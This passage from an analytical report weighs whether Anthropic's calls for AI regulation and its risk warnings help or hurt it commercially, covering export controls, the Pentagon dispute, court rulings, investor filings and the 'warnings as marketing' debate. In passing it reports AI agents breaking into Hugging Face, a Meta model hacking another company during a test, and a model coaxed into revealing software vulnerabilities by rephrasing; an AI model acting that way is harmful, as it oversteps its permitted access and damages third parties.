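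In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that Amodei called open source a "red herring" because nobody can learn how a language model works by reading its weights, as a programmer can with source code. This may be true, but it was a weak early reply, because customers who want a cheaper model don't have to understand how it works.

He answered more directly in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but thought it would do nothing about the dangers that worried him, because terrorists and hostile governments would ignore it. This is some evidence against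 the charge, because he rejected a rule with a clear commercial benefit to Anthropic. But rejecting it was also the easy position, because many technology companies had just signed a letter supporting open models.

Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but the same test can burden the two kinds unequally. If a closed model can provide dangerous information about viruses, its developer may be able to pass by adding a filter and monitoring users. Someone who downloads an open model can remove the filter, so its developer may have to make the model itself less capable. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market.

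The comparison with generic drugs leaves out a difference in risk. A generic drug does the same thing as the original, and a regulator can recall it, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If the tests measure how much harm each model could do as released, the extra burden on open models follows from the purpose of the rule, as DuPont's advantage from the CFC phase-out did. If the law instead required every developer to monitor its users, however harmless the model, it would exclude open models for no good reason, and the accusation would be fair.

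### Chip export controls

Limits on selling advanced chips to China fit the economists' condition better than any other measure Anthropic supports. They raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers and impose no compliance cost on Anthropic, which doesn't export chips. They could even lower Anthropic's costs by leaving more chips for American buyers. Because Δ*c* is therefore zero or negative, Anthropic gains from any increase in the price of AI.

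Amodei defends the controls on national security grounds. In the July 2026 statement he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government using superior AI to gain permanent military dominance, and that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The American government introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a commercial product, so the policy didn't begin as a favour to the company. Nvidia, the most prominent critic of the controls, also has a commercial stake, because it loses sales under them.

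Anthropic's support for export controls is therefore no evidence that it will accept a loss, because a company that cared only about profit could sensibly support them too. It isn't good evidence of bad faith either, because someone who sincerely feared Chinese military AI would support the same policy.

### Who ends up with the power

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to control the whole technology, and that raising rivals' costs is only a means to that end. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", according to Nusca (2025). Amodei called a similar description of his views the most outrageous lie he had ever heard. Anthropic said that he had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had asked for transparency rules that would bind Anthropic too.

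The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

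In his August 15 post replying to Baker, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely without any. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, and compared them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thought AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because better models need more computing power. Open weights would help only somewhat, he thought, since whoever owned the most chips could still run the most AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes his view that the right "rules of the road" could address the risks, restrain the frontier companies and still leave room for open models.

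He also wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models, which would hurt the frontier companies' business and help their challengers. A month later he described a coordinated slowdown that need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Both statements can be true if the frontier companies keep their positions relative to one another while the companies behind them catch up. But he stressed the commercial harm when answering a charge of regulatory capture, and said it could be avoided when asking competitors to join him.

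Sacks replied that an agency for AI would be like the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would be held up awaiting approval while China raced ahead. Kahn answered that San Francisco regulates sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although he accepted that big chains find the rules easier to follow. Sacks's complaint is also hard to reconcile with his accusation of capture. A queue that delayed the best American models would delay Anthropic's too, and the company would profit only if its rivals waited longer or customers had nowhere else to go.

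The comparison with courts helps Amodei's argument only if the regulator is independent. A court protects the weaker party partly because the stronger party doesn't choose or pay the judge. In the same post, Amodei supported Demis Hassabis's idea of an AI body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Stockbrokers fund FINRA through fees, and some of its governors come from the industry. An AI regulator on that model would fit Stigler's theory much better than SB 53 does, unless people from outside the frontier companies controlled its budget and wrote its tests.

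## What the stance earns and costs the company over time

A developer can also profit from calling for regulation without hurting any rival, if it gives up money now and earns more later. It is hard to judge whether Anthropic's position works this way, because people usually lump together how carefully the company builds its models, what it forbids customers to do with them, and which laws it supports. Customers, job applicants and officials may care about one of these and ignore the others. If a bank picks Claude for its security, for example, Anthropic didn't win that business by backing a California bill.

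### Customers and recruits

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which have good reason to prefer a supplier that seems careful. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company was telling prospective investors that it led the market for business AI. But another obvious explanation for this lead is that programmers like Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find buyers who thought two models equally good and check whether the sellers' reputations decided which one they bought.

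The clearest public reaction came from consumers. On February 28, a day after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public, Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American chart. Booth reports that it passed ChatGPT and that the dispute had helped the brand. But those users were responding to Anthropic's refusal to give the military something it wanted, and free downloads bring in little money by themselves. So there is moderate evidence that Anthropic's reputation attracts users, and almost none that its support for legislation does.

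The evidence is better for recruits. Vanessa Burbano ran field experiments in two online labour markets for *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016). She hired people for a short job and told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those told asked for lower pay, and the effect was largest among the best workers. An AI researcher with several high-paying offers is in a very different position from someone doing an hour of online work, but the experiments show that some people will accept less money to work for an employer they approve of.

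In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic had recruited came because of some responsible practice. Competition for staff drives what he calls a "race to the top". He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because each company is only looking after its own hiring, and he thinks people underestimate the effect for that reason. He also thinks the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead.

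A race to the top helps Anthropic's own business only until rivals catch up. If OpenAI copies a practice that had been drawing researchers to Anthropic, Anthropic loses that hiring advantage. A successful race therefore removes the advantage that motivates it, and Anthropic would have to keep finding new practices to stay ahead, which would be good for safety.

People who join a company for its principles may also leave over them. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned within the year. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A researcher who had joined for the salary would have had less reason to resign or to talk to a newspaper about it.

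### Gains that come through the law

A single federal law could spare a developer from tracking dozens of state laws that define the same terms differently. In his October 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei said Anthropic had long preferred a uniform approach. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have been the quickest way to remove them, but Anthropic had just opposed it because Congress was offering no federal rule in exchange. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

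The saving also depends on federal preemption. If federal law mainly sets minimum requirements, as Amodei says he wants, California can still add more and Anthropic saves little. The leaked draft he partly disowned would have saved it more. Even then, the gain would be small, because a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford separate paperwork for all fifty states.

Avoiding a disaster could be worth far more, because an accident at one developer may bring harsh rules for all. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators tightened the rules for every American nuclear plant. The utilities set up an institute that year to inspect one another, which is the subject of Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

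If a law lowers the chance of such an accident by *d*, and the crackdown after an accident would cost Anthropic *H*, the law is worth *d* × *H* to Anthropic. If *H* were $200 billion and *d* were two percentage points, that would be $4 billion, enough to cover substantial auditing costs. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *d* for any AI law. A larger problem is that OpenAI, Google and Meta would avoid the same crackdown without having antagonized officials in Washington. A developer interested only in this gain would rather let a competitor advocate the law, so the argument explains why the industry might want a law much better than it explains why Anthropic advocates one so publicly.

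The most cynical long-run gain is that a mild rule may reduce the demand for a strict one. If the mild rule costs the company *m* and lowers the chance of a strict rule, which would cost *S*, from *p* to *q*, the company profits when *m* < (*p* − *q*)*S*. If *S* is 100, *p* is 40 percent and *q* is 30 percent, the company should accept any mild rule that costs less than 10.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether *q* is lower than *p* in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Their experiments measured how companies' voluntary environmental programmes changed the demand for government regulation among three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry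 had joined.

Companies seem to regulate themselves more when the threat of regulation grows. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, examined releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. It used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership had grown.

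If these results carry over to AI, restraint that Anthropic practises alone gives it little protection. Its embedded evaluators would reassure legislators much more if OpenAI, Google and Meta all had them too. That gives Anthropic a second, more self-interested reason to want a race to the top.

But the experiments tested voluntary programmes, and Anthropic has asked for laws. A transparency law is perhaps mild enough to have the same calming effect. It could also have the opposite effect by giving legislators the evidence and expert staff they need to write a stricter law, in which case *q* is higher than *p* and the strategy backfires. Amodei said openly that he wanted disclosure for this purpose, and in June 2026 he called for binding law, which would be odd if he were trying to prevent it.

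A cynic could answer that he is now trying to prevent a stricter version of it. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Many dangerous models would not meet that threshold. The preemption theory therefore has not been ruled out. It has decent experimental support from another field, but the evidence about Anthropic is only circumstantial.

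### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has itself described how its stance could hurt the company. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in its October share filing are about risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote there that its views on AI safety could lead to its being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Axios, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Stanciuc lists possible forms of this, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa trouble for the company's staff. Anthropic also told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

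The law requires such warnings, so a risk's presence in the list is weak evidence that it is likely. But a few of Anthropic's statements are about the past, and these deserve more weight. Anthropic wrote that its public positions "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians, and that regulators have already used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than they do less transparent competitors. If the second statement is accurate, openness has put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals, though the company didn't estimate the cost in dollars.

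Anthropic said that it expected to continue its advocacy anyway. Lansing concludes that the company weighed the risk and thought it worth taking. The political damage may also be less lasting than it looked in the spring. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but in September Amodei attended the president's meeting of AI executives, after the two had reportedly discussed regulation at a private dinner. The White House then issued an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators. If Anthropic's rivals follow that advice, its disadvantage relative to them will shrink.

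### The Pentagon dispute

The government did Anthropic the most harm in a dispute over how Claude could be used. The American military had used Claude since 2024. By early 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government also forbade military suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the government.

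Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* adds that hundreds of millions were at risk from defence work alone. Rao was asking the court for protection, so he had a reason to stress the damage, and a judge suspended part of the government's action that month. Some of the loss was real, though. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, Anthropic also told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever won, and that customers might delay purchases because of it.

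Two courts then gave different accounts of why the government had acted. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the government's whole technical case was a four-page memorandum. It was written after two of the three actions that Anthropic had challenged, and it assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after delivery, a claim the government later dropped. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She struck down one of two designations and the ban on unrelated business, but left the military free to buy from other suppliers.

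The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation in September by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, and "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The majority thought the military had real grounds for worry, since Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's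 Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

On either court's account, Anthropic lost this business because of its position on how the military should use AI. Lin's ruling suggests that speaking out cost the company business, but Anthropic had spoken out about weapons and surveillance. It is plausible that years of argument over state laws used up some goodwill with the administration and made officials quicker to punish the company, but neither court found this. The Pentagon dispute therefore shouldn't be counted as a cost of supporting regulation. It is much better evidence that Anthropic will lose money over limits on use.

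### Export controls and the consumer-protection inquiry

On June 12 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg summarises media reports that traced the order to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and they told the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

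Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would provide the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that supported Anthropic on the main point, arguing that any model able to write secure code has this ability. If they were right, the government treated Anthropic more harshly than companies with similar products, the kind of treatment Anthropic later warned investors about. But the harsher treatment could have had several causes, such as the Pentagon quarrel or Amazon testing Fable and taking the result to officials, and nothing in the reporting connects the order to Anthropic's views on legislation.

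Those views did put the company in an awkward position. Amodei was asking that same month for a government able to stop a release, so he could hardly object to that power in principle, though he could object to the procedure. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding. A published test might have protected Anthropic in June, so a well-designed binding law looks somewhat less costly when the alternative is a sudden order from the Commerce Department.

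The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also been investigating since the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

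OpenAI's presence in the inquiry counts against the idea that the agency singled Anthropic out for its advocacy. Still, a reputation for safety can increase a company's risk under this kind of law. A seller is easier to accuse of deceiving customers if it promised a careful product and delivered a careless one than if it promised nothing. This risk comes from Anthropic's promises about its own conduct, so it would remain even if Anthropic stopped supporting bills.

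### The warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

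This suit is clearly connected to what executives have said, because the plaintiffs use their words as evidence. A warning shows that a company knew of a danger, and knowingly selling a dangerous product usually puts a seller in a worse legal position than selling it unknowingly. But product law can also penalise a maker for failing to warn. Meta is also a defendant, even though it has been quieter about the dangers.

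The nonprofits face a difficult case, and the court has not ruled. If they won everything, all five companies would have to stop together. Anthropic would lose an enormous amount, but its position among the five would change little, and Chinese developers would carry on. If the nonprofits lose, Anthropic will have paid some legal fees. Warnings made the suit easier to write, but it may never cost Anthropic much.

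### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the day Amodei published his call for a federal speed limit. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45, their highest close since listing, and the company's value grew by about $190 billion, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) pairs the two events in its headline, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the market had welcomed regulation.

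The overall market explains little of the rise. The S&P 500 gained 0.65 percent that day and the technology-heavy Nasdaq gained 1.45 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for only about 4.4 percentage points of the rise, leaving more than 11 unexplained.

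Plenty of other news could have moved share prices. The essay included a training delay and a 14-day waiting period as well as a proposed law, so investors reacting to the essay might not have been reacting to the law. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. 정 thinks bargain hunters were also buying after the previous week's fall. Investors were generally optimistic about AI. Alphabet rose 7.35 percent after the bank Jefferies praised Google's Gemini Neon model, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes several AI companies recovering from earlier losses.

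The shares were also volatile before Amodei published the essay. They closed just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and had fallen below $83 within a week. On the Friday before the essay, they rose 10.98 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Economists who study such events compare a day's movement with the share's usual swings, which they estimate from months of trading, but November 30 was only Anthropic's seventh trading day. Given the short record and Friday's rise, the 16 percent rise that accompanied the essay is weak evidence that the essay affected the price.

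Even if the essay caused the whole rise, investors might have liked the law because they thought it would protect Anthropic's lead, or ignored it because they expected Congress to do nothing. They might only have been relieved that the delay was six weeks and not six months. The price is decent evidence against the claim that Amodei's advocacy terrifies shareholders, but it doesn't show much more.

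### One year and ten

Whether the stance harms the company commercially depends on the time period considered. The table gives a rough judgement for each item. Its last column covers only Anthropic's support for regulation and its public warnings.

| Item | Over one year | Over ten years | Evidence that advocacy or warnings are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Small gain | Gain until rivals match it | Weak |
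| Recruits | Gain | Shrinks as rivals copy | Moderate for reputation, weak for advocacy |
| One national rule | None yet | Small saving, if it displaces state laws | Moderate |
| Fewer accidents | Little | Possibly huge, shared with rivals | Untested |
| Milder law | Little | Gain or loss | Moderate, from another industry |
| Political backlash | Some loss | Depends on who governs | Moderate |
| Pentagon exclusion | Large loss at risk | Unclear | Weak; one court rejected it |
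| Export controls | Interrupted sales | May return | None found |
| FTC inquiry | Legal costs | Fines or forced changes possible | Weak |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Legal costs | Small chance of an enormous loss | Strong |
| Obeying a binding law | None yet | Large cost, mostly shared with frontier rivals | Strong, if Congress passes one |

Over one year, the case that Anthropic's advocacy harmed it is fairly weak. Its public positions brought hostile attention and legal work, but these didn't stop it from raising $81.3 billion in November, the largest initial share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Perhaps it would have raised more if it had kept quiet. Its largest losses came from other things it did. Delaying its own models, which no law required, probably cost it more than its advocacy did.

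Within ten years, a binding law could pass and block a model that Anthropic had spent billions of dollars training. The advocacy would then have hurt Anthropic, unless the law also prevented a disaster that would have cost it more. Distant gains also have to be large to justify much sacrifice now. An investor who wants a 20 percent annual return would pay only about $16 billion today for a gain of $100 billion in ten years, and one content with 8 percent would pay about $46 billion. A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power can't wait very long for a return.

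I find it hard to combine these gains and losses into a single number, because the two largest, a binding law and an avoided disaster, have opposite effects on profit and nobody knows the size of either. Two equally well-informed developers could sincerely disagree about whether the stance would leave them better off after ten years. Long-run profit is therefore a weak explanation for advocacy unless the company said beforehand what it expected to gain. Otherwise, an observer can describe almost any sacrifice as an investment by assuming that the reward is still to come.

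## Whether warnings are good marketing

Warning about a product's dangers may benefit a developer soon, because the warning can also work as an advertisement. Someone who hears that a product might end the world may conclude that it is very capable. If enough investors and customers react this way, the developer loses nothing by warning them, and asking for regulation makes the advertisement more convincing.

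### Why danger might sell

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, reasons that companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling an enormously powerful technology. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction, and a tool capable of that can presumably also handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it.

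Warnings about jobs are even closer to a sales pitch, because the customers are employers, not the workers who would lose their jobs. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, the writer Cory Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of each worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. If that happened to a million workers earning $80,000 a year, AI companies would take in $40 billion a year. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs is therefore something like an offer to employers, even though it threatens their workers. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) made this point at the time, adding that he was also a salesman.

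Another advantage of extinction warnings for the seller is that they needn't put off individual customers. Suppose a bank expects a model to be worth $12 million a year. After hearing the developer's warnings, the bank decides that the model is more capable than it had thought, and worth $15 million, but also that each year brings a 2 percent chance of an accident costing the bank $200 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year, so the bank now values the model at only $11 million, less than before the warnings. But the bank faces the risk of human extinction whether or not it buys the model, since one contract makes almost no difference to that risk. If the developer had warned only of extinction, a selfish bank would ignore the risk when deciding what to pay, and would value the model at the full $15 million.

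Warnings of distant catastrophe may also make AI developers look good. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the heads of the American cigarette companies, who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talked up future dangers in 2023 to draw European politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the makers of AI could control it. If the warnings were meant as a diversion, they partly backfired, because the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were negotiating at the time, still ended up regulating the use of AI in hiring and gained extra requirements for the most powerful general models.

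### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism of a technology that accepts its makers' claims about its power and so spreads them. He was objecting to critics such as those who warned that social media companies could control people's minds, which was what the companies were telling advertisers. His later podcast interview with Vice also covered AI that fires nuclear missiles. In a newer version of this argument, which holds that warnings are good marketing, the makers supply the frightening criticism themselves.

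Sceptics usually trace the use of warnings as marketing back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. The press called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, so the episode now looks to many people like a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product to sell to the public in February 2019, but it needed money. It created a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

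In April 2026 Anthropic said that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Naureckas (2026), of the media watchdog FAIR, cites Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who found the move familiar. On the left, Katch, in *Capitalist Unrealism*, calls Anthropic's ethical reputation a "wildly successful branding campaign" that consists mainly of Amodei's dire warnings.

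The best-known name for such warnings is "doom trolling", which the computer scientist Cal Newport uses in *Dear AI Companies* (Newport). He says he lost patience with them when Anthropic published a report in June about AI that improves itself. He compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks a company that believes its own warnings should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and that one that doesn't is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

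Amodei answers the first charge by saying that others would build AI anyway. The second charge is that the warnings are marketing, and the Ford comparison fits it badly. Ford would surely sell fewer trucks if it warned that they catch fire, because that is a defect. A model that can break into a bank is dangerous because it does something difficult well. A warning about danger helps sell a product only when the danger comes from an ability that buyers want. A developer that cared only about sales would therefore talk about how much its models can do and keep quiet about whether it can control them.

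### Whether Mythos Preview deserved the alarm

A warning is more likely to be mere marketing if it is false. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (Newport) argued that Mythos Preview was a modest improvement. GPT-4 could already exploit most of the known flaws that researchers gave it in 2024, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown ones before Mythos Preview found thousands. The score on one cybersecurity benchmark rose from 66.6 to 83.1 percent, which Newport considered solid but incremental. The failure rate, however, fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent.

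Newport's other main evidence was an experiment by a security company, AISLE, in which eight cheap open-weight models all found a flaw that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. A reader pointed out in a comment on his post that AISLE had shown the models the faulty code, often with a hint. Mythos Preview had to search the whole program. Models also differed in how well they could exploit a flaw once they had found it. In Anthropic's tests, with some of Firefox's usual protections switched off, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the browser into working attacks 1 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Mythos Preview.

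Newport also cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, who had publicised the result about small models. Three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in makes April's general warning look much better than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, though it doesn't vindicate every claim about Mythos Preview, which is another company's model. Newport's advice to discount companies' claims until outsiders can check them is still sensible, but checking is hard when a company withholds the model. The partners who received Mythos Preview could at least see whether the flaws in their own software were real.

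### A fear older than the companies

In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for most of her career, argues that the concern is older than the companies. In 2009 she stayed with people who worried about AI, when there were about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In a survey she ran in 2016, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A reader of her post agreed that nobody had invented the risk to sell AI, but could not immediately say that nobody was using it that way.

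Many of the people who share the fear have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea was foolish and would probably increase the danger. They do have a book to sell, but they were giving this advice a decade before the book came out.

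Most industries try to keep danger out of their advertising. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements with mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats, and then a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988. The airline example suggests that reminding customers of danger is bad for business even when the company says it has the danger under control. It may not apply to AI, because the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it useful, whereas a higher risk of crashing does nothing to improve a flight.

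### An investor who wanted fewer warnings

The investor Gavin Baker criticizes Anthropic's warnings for nearly the opposite reason to Newport's. In August 2026 he argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI. He asked Amodei to try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*. According to Kahn, Baker worried that public hostility was making business difficult for AI companies and would weaken America's lead.

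Amodei replied that he had given the risks and the benefits about equal space, and that clips on social media made him sound gloomier than he was. He agreed that the public disliked AI but attributed this to a general distrust of companies and governments that went back decades. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he rejected "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", because most people now find it deceptive when a company says that AI will cure cancer. He thought "actually curing cancer" would work instead. Ma also reports his claim that being honest about risks was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and might be better.

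That last claim is about what works with an audience, so Amodei was partly defending his warnings as good public relations. Baker's complaint is still some evidence against the marketing argument, because he is a professional investor who wants the industry to prosper, and he thinks the warnings are costing it money. Anthropic's sales didn't obviously suffer. Its annualised revenue rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. But programmers wanted its coding tools, and Anthropic might have grown as fast or faster without the warnings.

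### Four predictions

If companies use warnings mainly to sell AI, they should behave differently from companies whose leaders believe what they are saying.

| Question | If warnings are mainly a way to sell | If the speakers mostly believe them |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies warn? | Rivals copy a message that works | Companies whose leaders were already worried |
| When are warnings loudest? | While a company is raising money | After new evidence of danger |
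| What happens before a share listing? | Warnings grow louder | Little changes, unless investors or lawyers object |
| What do insiders say? | Less in private, and nothing at their own expense | Much the same in private, and sometimes at their own expense |

### Whether rivals copy the message

Meta has promoted its AI with optimism rather than warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wrote in an August 2026 essay that "Everyone will soon have invention superpowers." The previous month, a marketing specialist told Fortune (2026) that a Meta video recalled the days when Facebook promised to connect friends and family. By then one of Meta's own models had hacked another company during a test, which Meta could have used in a frightening advertisement, but it chose a friendly message instead.

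Other large technology companies have mostly been reassuring too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. OpenAI has changed its emphasis more than once. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the public conversation about AI irresponsible. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) reports that Lehane wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Five months later, Altman supported a slowdown.

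Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so defenders of the companies are wrong when they sometimes group xAI with Meta as a developer that doesn't warn. He has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20 percent. In March 2023 he signed a call for a six-month pause on some AI development, and according to Fortune (2023) he officially launched xAI less than six months later. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his July 2026 proposal that rival developers review each other's best models before release, with the government as a last resort. After Amodei's September essay, he said on a podcast that the danger was "very significant at this point". *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him adding that people should believe staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who say their models are very dangerous. He was less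 frank there about his own product, but he has clearly warned about the technology.

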